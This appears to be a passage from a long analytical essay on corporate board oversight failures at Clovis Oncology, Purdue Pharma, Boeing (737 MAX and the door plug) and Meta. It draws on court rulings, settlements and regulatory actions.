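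FDA officials asked for more data in October, and on November 9 they told Clovis executives that they would count only confirmed responses. The chief executive, Patrick Mahaffy, briefed the board at a special meeting on November 15. Clovis published the confirmed rate the next day, and its shares fell 70%, wiping out more than $1 billion in market value. Clovis gave up its application for approval in May 2016, so rociletinib never reached the market.

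The drug also had a safety problem. In April 2014 the directors saw a report that 6.2% of patients had suffered severe QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, while Clovis was publicly describing the side effects as "manageable". Later board papers put the figure at 2.5%, but by late 2015 the company had reported 12% to the FDA.

### Why the experts did not object

The board was unusually well qualified to spot the difference between the two rates. One of the nine directors taught medicine at Harvard and had led many early trials of new targeted drugs. Another had sat on the boards of more than 40 life-science companies. Most of the others had run or financed health-care businesses.

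The directors argued that the counting rule was highly technical and that there was no evidence they had understood it. It is hard to believe that people with those careers did not, especially when the slides carried a warning label. They also argued, more plausibly, that rociletinib was on a faster approval track, on which the FDA accepted unconfirmed interim results. An October 2015 board report stated openly that Clovis would cite the unconfirmed 46% in its application. Slights thought the report could mean that the FDA had agreed to this, or that nobody had pointed it out to the FDA, and he left the question for later.

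Money and competition probably mattered too. Clovis had borrowed $287 million in September 2014, and it relied heavily on the response rate to win over investors. A director who insisted on a correction would have threatened the company's funding while AstraZeneca was pulling ahead. But the directors do not seem to have expected a collapse. Three sold some shares in the spring of 2015, but each kept at least 96% of their holding, and Slights dismissed the insider trading claims. Their behavior is consistent with hoping that the confirmed rate would catch up, though that does not excuse signing documents that gave the higher one.

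Slights ruled in October 2019, four months after the Blue Bell decision. He saw little chance that the shareholders could prove Clovis had no oversight system, because a board committee was responsible for compliance with FDA rules and the directors spent hours discussing the clinical trial. But he wrote that the directors had signed the annual report "with hands on their ears to muffle the alarms", and he let the case proceed on the shareholders' other claim, that the board had consciously ignored red flags about a mission-critical risk.

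The Clovis directors' diligence became evidence against them, because the slides let shareholders argue that the board had seen the problem and carried on. Avoiding detailed slides would instead expose directors to the kind of claim brought against Blue Bell's board, whose minutes contained almost nothing about listeria.

Slights was deciding only whether the case could go on, and he warned that the shareholders would find it hard to show that the board had caused the losses. Rociletinib might not have worked well enough. If so, a more careful board would have told investors the truth sooner and spared some trial patients serious side effects, but it would not have saved the drug. In separate cases, Clovis settled an investors' suit for $142 million and paid a $20 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission, while Mahaffy paid $250,000.

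### What Purdue's owners knew and ordered

The Sacklers had owned Purdue since the 1950s and always held a majority of the board seats, so the outside directors could not outvote them, and none seems to have tried. The judge in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts vs. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (Massachusetts Superior Court, 2019) noted that, by the state's account, the outside directors had voted with the family at every meeting described.

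OxyContin went on sale in 1996. In May 2007 a Purdue affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to a felony. It admitted that some employees had set out to mislead doctors by marketing OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers. Three executives, none of them a Sackler, pleaded guilty as individuals.

Seven members of the family voted as directors for the plea and for settlements that required Purdue to look for doctors who showed signs of improper prescribing, stop promoting its drugs to them and report them to the authorities. All seven certified in writing that they had read the new federal compliance rules and would obey them. After that, they could not plausibly claim to be unaware of the danger.

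A complaint by the Massachusetts Attorney General gives detailed evidence of what came next, citing board reports, minutes and emails. From April 2007 to June 2008, staff told the directors about 3,288 reports of possible abuse or diversion (the leakage of prescription drugs into illegal use). Staff had made field inquiries into 130 of them, about 4%. The number of reports per quarter rose from 572 to 890 over the period, while the number of inquiries hardly changed. According to the complaint, Purdue's compliance hotline also received tips in this period, and the company passed none of them on to the authorities.

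The directors responded mainly by pushing for more sales. In February 2008 they ordered management to hire 100 more sales representatives, after hearing that the new hires could make 12,000 extra visits to prescribers a month. The same month Richard Sackler, a director and former chief executive, told managers to measure performance by "giving higher measures to higher strengths". Stronger pills earned more and carried more risk of addiction and overdose. Between June 2008 and March 2009 the board voted to pay the family about $974 million.

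A private memo Richard Sackler wrote in April 2008 helps explain those payments. He told relatives that owning Purdue was a "dangerous concentration of risk", and proposed that they sell the company or take more cash out of it. He also wanted a chief executive who would stay loyal to the family under pressure. The board chose his candidate, John Stewart, that June.

The board continued to receive warnings for years. In 2009, according to the state, it learned that promotional materials, including discount cards for OxyContin patients, were causing compliance problems. It kept approving the cards until at least 2013. In November 2012 staff presented a study of 57,000 patients, which found that those on the highest doses stayed on the drug longest. The staff recommended more training for sales representatives. In March 2013 the directors heard that deaths from drug overdoses had more than tripled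 since 1990.

That summer the consulting firm McKinsey advised the board to "Turbocharge the Sales Engine" by sending representatives to the heaviest prescribers, who wrote 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as other prescribers. The Justice Department later alleged that five of the Sacklers approved the resulting campaign, "Evolve to Excellence", after learning that the legitimate market for Purdue's opioids had shrunk. It also alleged that Purdue's representatives met more than 300 times with one doctor whom patients called "the Candyman".

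Richard Sackler had detailed information about Purdue's sales, so the usual explanation for a passive board, that directors know less than managers, does not fit here. He asked for raw spreadsheets on weekends, redid the sales forecasts himself and went into the field with sales representatives. The head of sales eventually begged the chief executive to "reduce the direct contact of Richard into the organization".

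### The directors' defense

The directors answered that they had received management's reports and voted on staffing and budgets, as boards ordinarily do, and they accused the state of misrepresenting the documents. Purdue Pharma (2019) added that most opioid overdoses by then involved heroin or illicit fentanyl. It also complained that the state had cited an independent report as criticism of the company's harder-to-abuse version of OxyContin, when the same report credited that version with averting thousands of cases of abuse.

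The fentanyl argument is much more relevant to how many deaths Purdue caused than to what its directors knew about their own product. The argument about ordinary votes is better, since any drug company's board might approve a larger sales force. But few boards do so months after their company has admitted deceiving doctors, and directors do not ordinarily tell managers to reward sales of the strongest pills. The Massachusetts Superior Court judge reasoned that after 2007 the directors had a "heightened, affirmative duty" to watch for deception. After examining documents that included board minutes, the judge refused to dismiss any of the directors from the case. That ruling was about whether Massachusetts could sue people from other states, and it again took the allegations as true.

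### The second plea and the new owner

On November 24, 2020, Purdue pleaded guilty to three more felonies. It admitted that from 2007 to 2017 it had told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that it had an effective program against diversion while marketing opioids to more than 100 prescribers it had good reason to suspect of diversion. It also admitted paying two doctors to write more prescriptions, and paying an electronic health records company for referrals. The Sacklers separately agreed to pay $225 million to settle the federal government's civil claims, which remain allegations. The deal did not protect any individual from criminal charges.

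Purdue's sentencing had to wait for its bankruptcy case. The US Supreme Court rejected an earlier settlement in 2024 because it would have shielded the Sacklers from lawsuits without the consent of everyone with a claim against them. In January 2025 the parties agreed on a $7.4 billion replacement, and a judge approved the bankruptcy plan that November, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025). On April 28, 2026, a federal judge sentenced Purdue to a fine of $3.544 billion and $2 billion in forfeiture. Purdue will pay much less than that in cash. According to the Justice Department's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, up to $1.775 billion of the forfeiture can be offset by money going to state, local and tribal governments, and the fine became another claim in the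 bankruptcy.

The settlement took effect on May 1, 2026, and Purdue ceased to exist. The Sacklers are to contribute up to $6.5 to $7 billion, including $1.5 billion paid that day, and individual victims will receive up to $865 million, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. The family may no longer take part in the US opioid business, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Purdue Pharma dissolved as $7.4B opioid settlement takes effect*. In October 2026 a bankruptcy judge refused to halt the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, and the proceeds will go toward the settlement, according to Colliander (2026), *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*.

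Purdue's business now belongs to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which still makes opioids but may not promote them. A nonprofit, the Knoa Foundation, owns the whole company, as foundations have long owned some other companies. Knoa Pharma (2026) announced that the foundation has three trustees and the company four directors, none with past ties to Purdue, but the interim chief executive was Purdue's chief legal officer. A court injunction limits how the company operates, and an independent monitor, former Montana governor Steve Bullock, checks that it complies. Knoa's designers evidently did not think new owners and a new board would be enough.

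### Who acted when the boards did not

Getting safety information to the board, the obvious remedy after Blue Bell, would have done little at these three companies. Merck's directors needed the result of a trial that nobody had run, and they seem to have accepted management's reading of the ambiguous data they had. Clovis's directors received information that included the crucial word "unconfirmed" and allegedly did not act on it. Purdue's directors asked for more data than their staff could easily supply, and used the data to press for sales.

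Each board also had a different financial reason to leave things as they were. Vioxx was one of Merck's biggest products. Clovis needed new investors to survive. The Sacklers were paying themselves from the profits on OxyContin, which made up more than 90% of Purdue's sales in 2007. Independent directors might have helped most at Purdue, but only if the family could not have outvoted them.

The outsiders who intervened had no such stake. Trial-safety monitors are doctors and statisticians who do not work for the company. In a blinded trial like APPROVe, patients and their doctors do not know who is taking the drug and who is taking the placebo. The monitors compare the two groups at intervals and can recommend stopping, often under rules they agreed on before any results came in. The company can reject their advice, but an executive who did so would have to explain why patients were still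 taking a drug that independent experts considered unsafe, which is much more awkward than disagreeing with a worried director.

Monitors look at only one trial, though, and they can misjudge what they see. In late 1999 VIGOR's monitors saw more deaths and heart problems in the Vioxx group, but they let the trial continue and asked for a separate analysis of the heart results. No monitors could have caught Purdue's problem, because ordinary patients and street buyers were misusing OxyContin outside any trial.

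The FDA was most effective before a product went on sale. Clovis could not sell rociletinib without approval, so officials only had to ask for the confirmed figures and wait. Vioxx was already on the market, and the FDA, which could not order a label change at the time, spent many months negotiating over the label. Regulators are likely to face similar difficulty with any product that a company can launch without permission, since they then have to build a case against something customers already use.

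Officials intervened repeatedly over OxyContin but failed for years to stop the harm. Pharmacies provided some restraint. After federal action against Walgreens in 2013, the chain's purchases of OxyContin fell 18%, and McKinsey advised Purdue's board to lobby Walgreens to relax its new safeguards. At Purdue's 2026 sentencing, Judge Madeline Cox Arleo told victims, "Your government failed you," according to Fox Business' *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case* (2026). Officials failed partly because they depended on Purdue for information. The DEA limits how much of an opioid each company may manufacture, and Purdue admitted seeking higher limits using data that included prescriptions from doctors it had good reason to suspect.

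## Boeing and the 737 MAX

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new aircraft until a regulator has approved the design. In the United States that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the Boeing 737 MAX before deliveries began in May 2017. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Boeing's directors had 19 weeks to act on the warning from the first crash before the second happened.

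Shareholders sued the directors after obtaining about 44,100 company documents, including minutes and emails. The fullest account of what happened in the boardroom is *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), the ruling that let the suit go ahead. Morgan Zurn, the Delaware judge, had to take the shareholders' allegations as true, though she also compared them with the documents. The directors dispute parts of the account, and the suit settled without a trial.

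### How the MCAS software worked

The MAX was a new version of an old aircraft, with larger engines that burned less fuel. Boeing had to position them differently on the wings, which tended to tilt the nose too far up in flight, and this can make an aircraft stall. When changes to the aircraft's shape did not solve the problem, Boeing's engineers turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

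In the original design, MCAS acted only if the aircraft had both a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) and a high G-force. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing dropped the G-force condition so that the software would also work at low speeds. After that, a reading from one sensor on the outside of the aircraft was enough to activate MCAS. Birds, lightning and ice could all cause false readings, and the FAA received more than 216 reports of these sensors failing between 2004 and 2019. If the sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could pull it back up, but MCAS could repeatedly push it down again.

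Boeing's own analysis found that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if the pilots took more than ten seconds to recognize it and respond. The company assumed they would need only four. But the manuals for US airlines contained no real description of MCAS, so pilots would have struggled to recognize a failure. Boeing had a commercial reason to say little about the software. It had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could train for the MAX on a tablet computer, without expensive simulator sessions, and a powerful new flight-control system might have led the FAA to require those sessions after all. Boeing's technical pilots did not tell the FAA how the 2016 change had widened the software's role, and the FAA deleted all mention of MCAS from its report on pilot training.

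Some engineers had noticed the weakness. In 2013 they proposed a backup system that could detect a false reading, but managers rejected it because it would cost more and require more pilot training. Another engineer asked in late 2015 whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS. The directors seem to have heard none of this. Their lawyer told Zurn that nothing in the documents suggested anyone had briefed them on MCAS before the first crash.

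### What the board asked, and what it was set up to hear

The board approved the MAX in August 2011. Airbus was selling large numbers of its fuel-efficient A320neo, and Boeing could redesign the 737 in about six years, while a new aircraft might take ten. The directors asked about engine options, staffing, the schedule and the penalties in customers' contracts. According to three people at the meeting, none asked how larger engines would affect safety. The board then gave the chief executive, James McNerney, full authority over the final specifications, production and delivery, without requiring him to come back to it.

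If the directors had asked about safety in 2011, it would probably have achieved little, because Boeing had not yet designed MCAS. Their more serious mistake was giving up any further say. Management did not have to consult them before Boeing rejected the backup system in 2013, told the FAA in 2014 that MCAS was not critical to safety, or expanded the software's role in 2016.

The board had no other reliable way of hearing about them. None of its five committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but concentrated on whether Boeing had the money, suppliers and factory capacity to build the MAX quickly. It never discussed the aircraft's safety between the start of development and the grounding in 2019. A yearly company-wide risk review also focused on production and finance. When directors did hear about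 safety, it was often about injuries to factory workers.

Boeing's employees could report a dangerous design to an internal Safety Review Board, but mid-level managers ran it and it did not report to the directors. John Briggs, a director until 2011, said that the board of directors "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Several airlines, including Delta, United and Southwest, did have board-level safety oversight. Boeing's directors had reason to think they might need it too, because the FAA had grounded the company's 787 after battery fires in 2013, and in 2015 Boeing had agreed to pay $12 million to settle cases that included quality control failures.

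In the summer of 2018 a manager at the MAX factory in Renton, Washington, warned the head of the 737 program that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He said he had seen the military shut down operations over far smaller safety problems. The program head replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. No such complaint reached the board. If this one had, the directors would have learned that the factory was overstretched, but not about MCAS.

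### The 19 weeks between the crashes

Dennis Muilenburg, McNerney's successor, was both chief executive and chair of the board when Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Almost everything the directors heard about the crash from inside Boeing came from him or his executives.

| Date | What the directors heard | What the board did |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2018 | A half-page email from Muilenburg calling the MAX safe, with no mention of MCAS | No recorded action |
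| November 13 | A Wall Street Journal report that pilots had not known about MCAS; a memo from Muilenburg calling the charge that Boeing had withheld information "categorically false" | David Calhoun, the lead director, advised Muilenburg to write to the board |
| November 23 | A briefing by phone; management's notes for it explained MCAS and a planned software change | First met about the crash, on a call that directors could skip; no minutes |
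| December 16–17 | A legal memo that covered the crash, with five minutes set aside for it | Concentrated on production and deliveries |
| January 16 and February 13, 2019 | Monthly reports on a software "enhancement", strong sales and plans to build 57 aircraft a month | No recorded action |
| February 24–25 | A legal update from the general counsel, Michael Luttig | Postponed any investigation of its own |

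Management had a much more alarming assessment. The FAA estimated that, without a software fix, MCAS would cause a fatal crash in the existing fleet every two to three years, and Boeing's analysis was consistent with this. At that rate, the chance of another crash within 19 weeks was roughly 11% to 17%. The documents don't show that anyone gave the directors this estimate, or that any director asked how likely another crash was.

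Some directors were following the story. Arthur Collins forwarded a summary of the Journal article to Muilenburg and said he assumed the board would get a briefing. Kenneth Duberstein, a former lead director, was more worried about the company's image. "Press is terrible," he wrote, and he urged a more aggressive response to concerns about the 737 line, deliveries and the crash. When the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, Muilenburg warned the finance chief not to let the manual become a requirement that delayed upcoming deliveries.

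The board's last chance to investigate for itself came in February 2019, when the directors resolved to wait until regulators had finished their investigations, or until they decided that an internal one was appropriate. Boards often have good reasons to let official investigators go first, and here the investigators had the flight recorder. But airlines were still flying the MAX, and the directors set no conditions on its use while they waited. In early 2019, Luttig and Muilenburg learned of text messages from 2016 in which Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote that he had "unknowingly" lied to regulators. Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department that February, but not to the FAA until October.

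### Who grounded the aircraft

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. The pilots had followed Boeing's recommended emergency procedure but could not regain control. By the next day, a third of the world's MAX fleet had been grounded. Muilenburg told the board on March 12 that foreign regulators were responding to "public/political pressure, not by any new facts". He was also talking to the US transportation secretary and President Trump to try to keep the aircraft flying. One director, Edward Liddy, praised his "strong leadership".

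On March 13 the FAA found that the Ethiopian aircraft had repeatedly dived and climbed as the Lion Air one had, and it became the last major regulator to ground the MAX. By Zurn's account, the board discussed a grounding only after the FAA had acted over Boeing's objection. But the directors' lawyers, Abrams and Shindel (2021), wrote in *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the board learned of MCAS's possible role on the evening of March 12, met the next morning and recommended grounding the aircraft.

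Even if the directors' account of that morning is right, foreign regulators had already grounded much of the fleet. The board's minutes and agendas from November to March show no discussion of a grounding. Before the second crash, the directors had learned of the danger, partly from newspapers, but there is no evidence that they demanded more evidence, set conditions, or delayed or stopped deliveries.

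### What the board did afterward

Two days after the grounding, Collins suggested that the board devote an entire meeting to quality. He and Calhoun had both been directors of Medtronic, a medical device company, where Collins had opened every board meeting with product safety, before finances. On April 4 the board set up a temporary committee to examine how Boeing designed and built aircraft. At a board meeting later that month, the directors spent about two and a quarter hours on the MAX and, for the first time, looked critically at MCAS, the certification process and pilot training.

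On May 6, eight weeks after the second crash, the new committee formally asked for information about the cause of the crashes. No board committee had done so before. Its chair, the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, was the only director present at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions, so the other directors probably learned less from them than the number of sessions suggests. On the committee's advice, the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August. In September the board added a safety organization within the company to investigate employees' complaints.

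Boeing kept building MAXs that it could not deliver, then announced in December 2019 that it would suspend production from January. The halt limited the cost of undelivered aircraft but did not protect passengers, because regulators had already stopped airlines from flying the MAX.

The board was just as slow to replace Muilenburg. It took away his role as chair in October 2019, but on November 5 Calhoun, the new chair, said publicly that Muilenburg "has done everything right". On December 22, after the FAA had reprimanded Muilenburg and the New York Times had published a critical article, the directors voted to dismiss him. They publicly called his departure a resignation and later a retirement, which let him keep unvested shares worth about $38.6 million. A lawyer for a shareholder who objected to the settlement later put Muilenburg's total exit package at $62 million. The shareholders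 challenged the award of the shares, but Zurn dismissed that claim because the directors could legitimately want to spare Boeing a damaging public fight.

Calhoun, a director since 2009, became chief executive in January 2020. He later said the board had never seriously questioned Muilenburg's strategy, partly because Boeing was enjoying its best run in years before the first crash.

### The directors' case

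The directors can point out that the FAA had certified the MAX and, after the first crash, had estimated the risk and still let the aircraft fly. They had no obvious reason to think they understood flight software better than the agency and Boeing's engineers, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on a company's officers.

Abrams and Shindel argued that the directors had done more than Zurn's ruling suggested. Muilenburg briefed them repeatedly after the Lion Air crash, and the November 23 call was entirely about the crash. The directors heard that Boeing's engineers and the FAA considered the 737 MAX safe to fly. Information was slow to arrive because the plane had crashed into the sea in Indonesia. The lawyers also objected to Zurn treating Collins's email as evidence that the directors knew their oversight had fallen short. Collins had written that he did not believe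 Boeing had a systemic quality problem. The lawyers warned that if judges hold proposals for improvement against directors, no director will dare to make them after an accident.

This defense is fairly convincing for the period before the first crash. A safety committee would have relied largely on the same managers who had told the FAA that MCAS was not critical to safety. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), even the shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, said it would have been very difficult to show that better oversight would have led Boeing to fix the MAX before the Lion Air crash.

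It is much less convincing for the 19 weeks that followed. By mid-November the directors knew that newspapers were accusing Boeing of withholding information from pilots, and they relied on the accused managers to tell them whether that was true. The FAA's approval was not an independent check either, because Boeing had never updated its safety assessment to reflect the 2016 changes. Muilenburg later said that Boeing would have grounded the fleet right after the first accident if it had known then what it knew later. A board inquiry might have uncovered some of that information, but it is uncertain whether it would have done so before March 10, particularly as the directors did not consider starting one until late February.

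Zurn let the suit continue on both grounds of the Caremark test. She compared the board's lack of a safety committee and safety reports with the gaps at Blue Bell, and she treated the Lion Air crash as a red flag that the directors had ignored. She later stressed that she had not found them liable.

### $237.5 million, paid by insurers

The two sides settled for $237.5 million in November 2021, and Zurn approved the deal the following February. The directors' and officers' insurers paid all of it, and the directors denied any wrongdoing. The money went to Boeing, less $18.3 million for the shareholders' lawyers. Boeing had separately agreed with the Justice Department in January 2021 to pay about $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, including $500 million for the victims' families.

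In 2020 Boeing put its costs from the MAX crisis at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation. The settlement recovered about 1.06% of that total, or 0.97% after lawyers' fees. The insurance policies covered up to $550 million, and the settlement used 43% of that. The full $550 million would have paid for only 2.4% of the losses.

These percentages understate the settlement relative to the directors' alleged failings. Boeing would have had enormous costs even if the board had grounded the MAX right after the first crash, because the company would still have had to fix the aircraft. The shareholders' stronger claim covered only the extra cost of waiting, such as compensation for the second crash and a longer grounding. Friedlander said this extra cost was far less than $20 billion, though probably more than the insurance would cover.

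One objecting shareholder wanted the directors to pay something themselves, and his lawyer suggested that $1 million from Muilenburg would have sent a signal. Zurn replied that nobody had proved the directors liable. Friedlander had told her that the insurers would not have funded a deal that also required the directors to pay.

Boeing also agreed to changes in how the board worked:

- At least three directors must have a background in aviation, engineering or product safety.
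- Only independent directors may sit on the Aerospace Safety Committee, and executives must tell it about employees' safety complaints and significant communications with the FAA.
- The chief aerospace safety officer must report to the full board at least twice a year.
- Different people must serve as chief executive and chair.
- Employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf can take concerns to a neutral ombudsperson.

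### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew off the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX at about 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use as an exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts were missing. The supplier Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To replace the rivets, workers at Boeing's Renton factory removed the bolts and opened the plug, then closed it without putting the bolts back. None of the workers on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work. In their final report, in June 2025, the investigators described the errors as symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues".

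This time the board had a system for hearing about safety. According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), directors discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting, and the Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Management told the directors about inexperienced workers, defective parts from Spirit, repairs to earlier mistakes, and debris left in aircraft. Boeing also paused 737 production three times in 2022 and postponed a planned increase in output. In October 2023 the board approved a $100 million investment in Spirit to help with its finances and operations.

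Although the directors now received far more documents, they still do not seem to have heard about the particular weakness behind the accident. Management had similarly not passed on the listeria tests to the directors at Blue Bell. According to a later plea agreement, the FAA had acted against Boeing many times since 2019 over its policy on recording the removal of parts. Reports to Boeing's board in 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and formal notices, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what these were about.

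The reforms are better judged by a problem the directors were already watching than by one accident, which cannot show that the reforms failed. Boeing's workers sometimes certified manufacturing steps as complete when they had not done them correctly. The 2023 report to directors said that such errors had held steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". The board could have told management not to raise output until the figures improved, but Zurn's ruling mentions no such condition.

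Within hours of the January 2024 accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft, and on January 24 it effectively capped production of the MAX at 38 a month until Boeing satisfied it on quality. After an audit, the FAA alleged 97 violations at Boeing and Spirit. The directors reacted much faster than in 2018. The safety committee met within a day of the accident and twice more the following week, and some of its members inspected the Renton factory on January 18. But Boeing's main pause in production at Renton came only on January 25, the day after the FAA's cap. In June 2024 the board approved buying Spirit, which management hoped would improve the quality of parts.

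Shareholders sued the directors again, but Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. The shareholders had listed 95 pages of warnings that they said the board had ignored. Zurn found that many concerned ordinary business risks, that others had nothing to do with the door plug, and that management had been working on the problems it reported. She quoted the defense's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." As in the General Motors case, having a reporting system helped protect the directors even though it had not prevented the failure. A federal class action by investors, alleging that Boeing misled them about safety, was still pending when Zurn ruled.

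Outside agencies were still supervising Boeing in 2025. The Justice Department had concluded that the company broke its 2021 agreement, and in May 2025 they signed a two-year deal requiring Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the crash victims' families. The FAA raised its production cap to 42 aircraft a month that October. The shareholders' settlement required Boeing to keep the ombudsperson for five years and the other reforms for at least four. If the four years began when Zurn approved the settlement, they ended in February 2026, and the board may now be free to relax most of these reforms on its own.

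## Meta: a board that its chief executive can outvote

Boeing's directors took nine months after the second crash to dismiss their chief executive, but their decision was final. If Meta's directors dismissed Mark Zuckerberg, he might be able to reverse the decision. He founded the company, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and is its chief executive, board chair and controlling shareholder, with enough votes to replace any director who opposes him.

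Shareholders and state governments have sued Meta over its handling of users' private data and its effects on teenagers. Their suits uncovered many internal documents about what Zuckerberg and other executives decided, but much less about what the rest of the board knew. Two of the trials ended in settlements before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

### Ten votes a share

Meta has two classes of ordinary shares. A Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. Founders use dual-class structures like this to sell most of a company without giving up control.

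According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the company had about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares on April 1, 2026, and Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares. His shares made up 13.5% of the total but carried 3.42 billion of the 5.62 billion votes, or 60.8%. He would win by more than 21 percentage points even if every other shareholder voted against him.

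Meta is a "controlled company", so Nasdaq exempts it from the usual rule that most directors must be independent. Meta follows the rule anyway. Of the 12 board candidates it put forward in May 2026, all but Zuckerberg were independent, a slightly higher share than the S&P 500 average.

Some of these directors nevertheless have ties to Meta or to Zuckerberg. From 2017 to 2019, Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that nominates directors, was finance chief of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization Zuckerberg founded with his wife. Six directors are senior executives of companies that bought advertising from Meta, and Meta paid three of those companies for services. The board concluded that none of these ties interfered with the directors' independent judgment. That may well be right, since the directors are mostly wealthy people with other careers. But they all need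 Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board, and Nasdaq's definition of independence doesn't take that into account.

### If the directors dismissed him

Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so the 11 independent directors could legally vote to dismiss Zuckerberg. They would not need him to call the meeting, because the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy Treasury secretary, can call special meetings and add items to the agenda. The independent directors also meet without management at every regular board meeting.

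If the board dismissed Zuckerberg, he would keep his shares. All of Meta's directors come up for election every year, and shareholders can nominate candidates besides those chosen by the nominating committee. Within a year, he could therefore propose a new board, elect it with his own votes and have it reappoint him. He might not have to wait for the annual meeting, since a majority of the votes is usually enough to remove directors at any time.

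The directors still have some power. Dismissing Zuckerberg, even briefly, or resigning as a group would show employees, regulators and investors that 11 people with inside information no longer trusted him. He might accept some restrictions on a product to avoid that. But the directors would be relying on embarrassment, and they could use the threat only once. Zuckerberg also wouldn't need to threaten to resign to keep his position, as Paul Kruse had to before Blue Bell's board would let him stay on as chair.

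Boards can also influence a chief executive through pay, but Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year and receives no bonus or new shares. In 2026 a shareholder asked Meta to report on tying executives' pay to improvements in child safety. The board opposed the proposal, arguing that its pay program already encouraged executives to focus on the company's priorities. Tying pay to child safety could have affected Zuckerberg's deputies but would have given him no financial reason to change anything.

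Outside shareholders have repeatedly tried to end the dual-class structure. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan proposed one vote per share in 2026, and said the idea had 88% support among outside shareholders the year before. The board again recommended voting against it, and Barchart reported that shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals at the May meeting. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg hold 39.2% of the votes, so they cannot pass anything he opposes.

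### The beauty filters

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research from Facebook, as Meta was then called. According to one presentation, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The finding was a reason for concern but not proof of harm, because it relied on the girls' own beliefs about what had affected them and had no comparison group.

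By then Zuckerberg had already made a decision directly related to body image. Some Instagram filters altered users' faces in photos to imitate the results of plastic surgery. In November 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president of product design, emailed other executives proposing to "disallow effects that mimic plastic surgery", according to court documents that Silicon Republic described. She mentioned mental health experts' concerns in the email.

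Zuckerberg vetoed the ban, according to a lawsuit by more than 30 states (Fortune, 2023). The states allege that he dismissed the concerns as "paternalistic" and said he had seen "no data" that the filters were harmful, although he had received a document setting out the experts' agreement on the dangers (Maryland Matters, *Meta admits it does ‘very little’*). Hermiston Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg may be hiding a dirty secret*, a less reliable source, dates the veto to April 2020 and adds that he cited demand for the filters. Meta denied the states' allegations (WNYC, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*).

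It was reasonable for Zuckerberg to want data. Experts can agree about a danger that turns out to be small, and plenty of users evidently enjoyed the filters. But Meta was better placed than anyone to collect it. It could have removed the filters for a random sample of teenagers and, some months later, compared how they and other teenagers felt about their bodies. In the meantime, it could have blocked the filters only for users under 18.

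In the reported court documents, the proposal goes from Stewart to other executives and then to Zuckerberg, with no mention of a board discussion. Zuckerberg chaired the board, so at least one director knew about the dispute, but it is not publicly known whether he told the others. It would have been normal for him not to, since a photo filter costs almost nothing compared with an aircraft or a drug.

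The directors had much less excuse for being uninformed after the Journal's articles appeared. Any of them could have asked Zuckerberg which proposals to protect teenagers he had turned down, and his answer should have included the filters, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked.

That same year Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs, asked for more staff to work on users' well-being. He forwarded a colleague's request to Zuckerberg and wrote that the mental health of young users was becoming "increasingly urgent". According to the court documents, Zuckerberg did not respond for months. When Clegg tried again in November 2021, Susan Li, then a finance vice president, replied that staffing was too "constrained". Massachusetts made similar allegations in its own lawsuit, according to The Hill's *Zuckerberg ‘vetoed,’ ‘ignored’ plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms*.

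The states made these documents public because they supported the states' case. If Zuckerberg approved other safety proposals in those years, the states had no reason to quote the emails that showed it. The filter veto is therefore good evidence that Zuckerberg had the final say at Meta, but weaker evidence of how often he used it to reject safety proposals.

Meta has since given a board committee explicit responsibility for young users. The audit and privacy committee, formed in June 2025, oversees "youth health and well-being" along with financial reporting, tax, cybersecurity, generative AI, privacy and legal compliance. It replaced two committees, one of which had dealt only with privacy and product compliance. It has three members and met five times in the second half of 2025, so it probably cannot spend much time on any one of these subjects.

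### The shareholders' privacy suit

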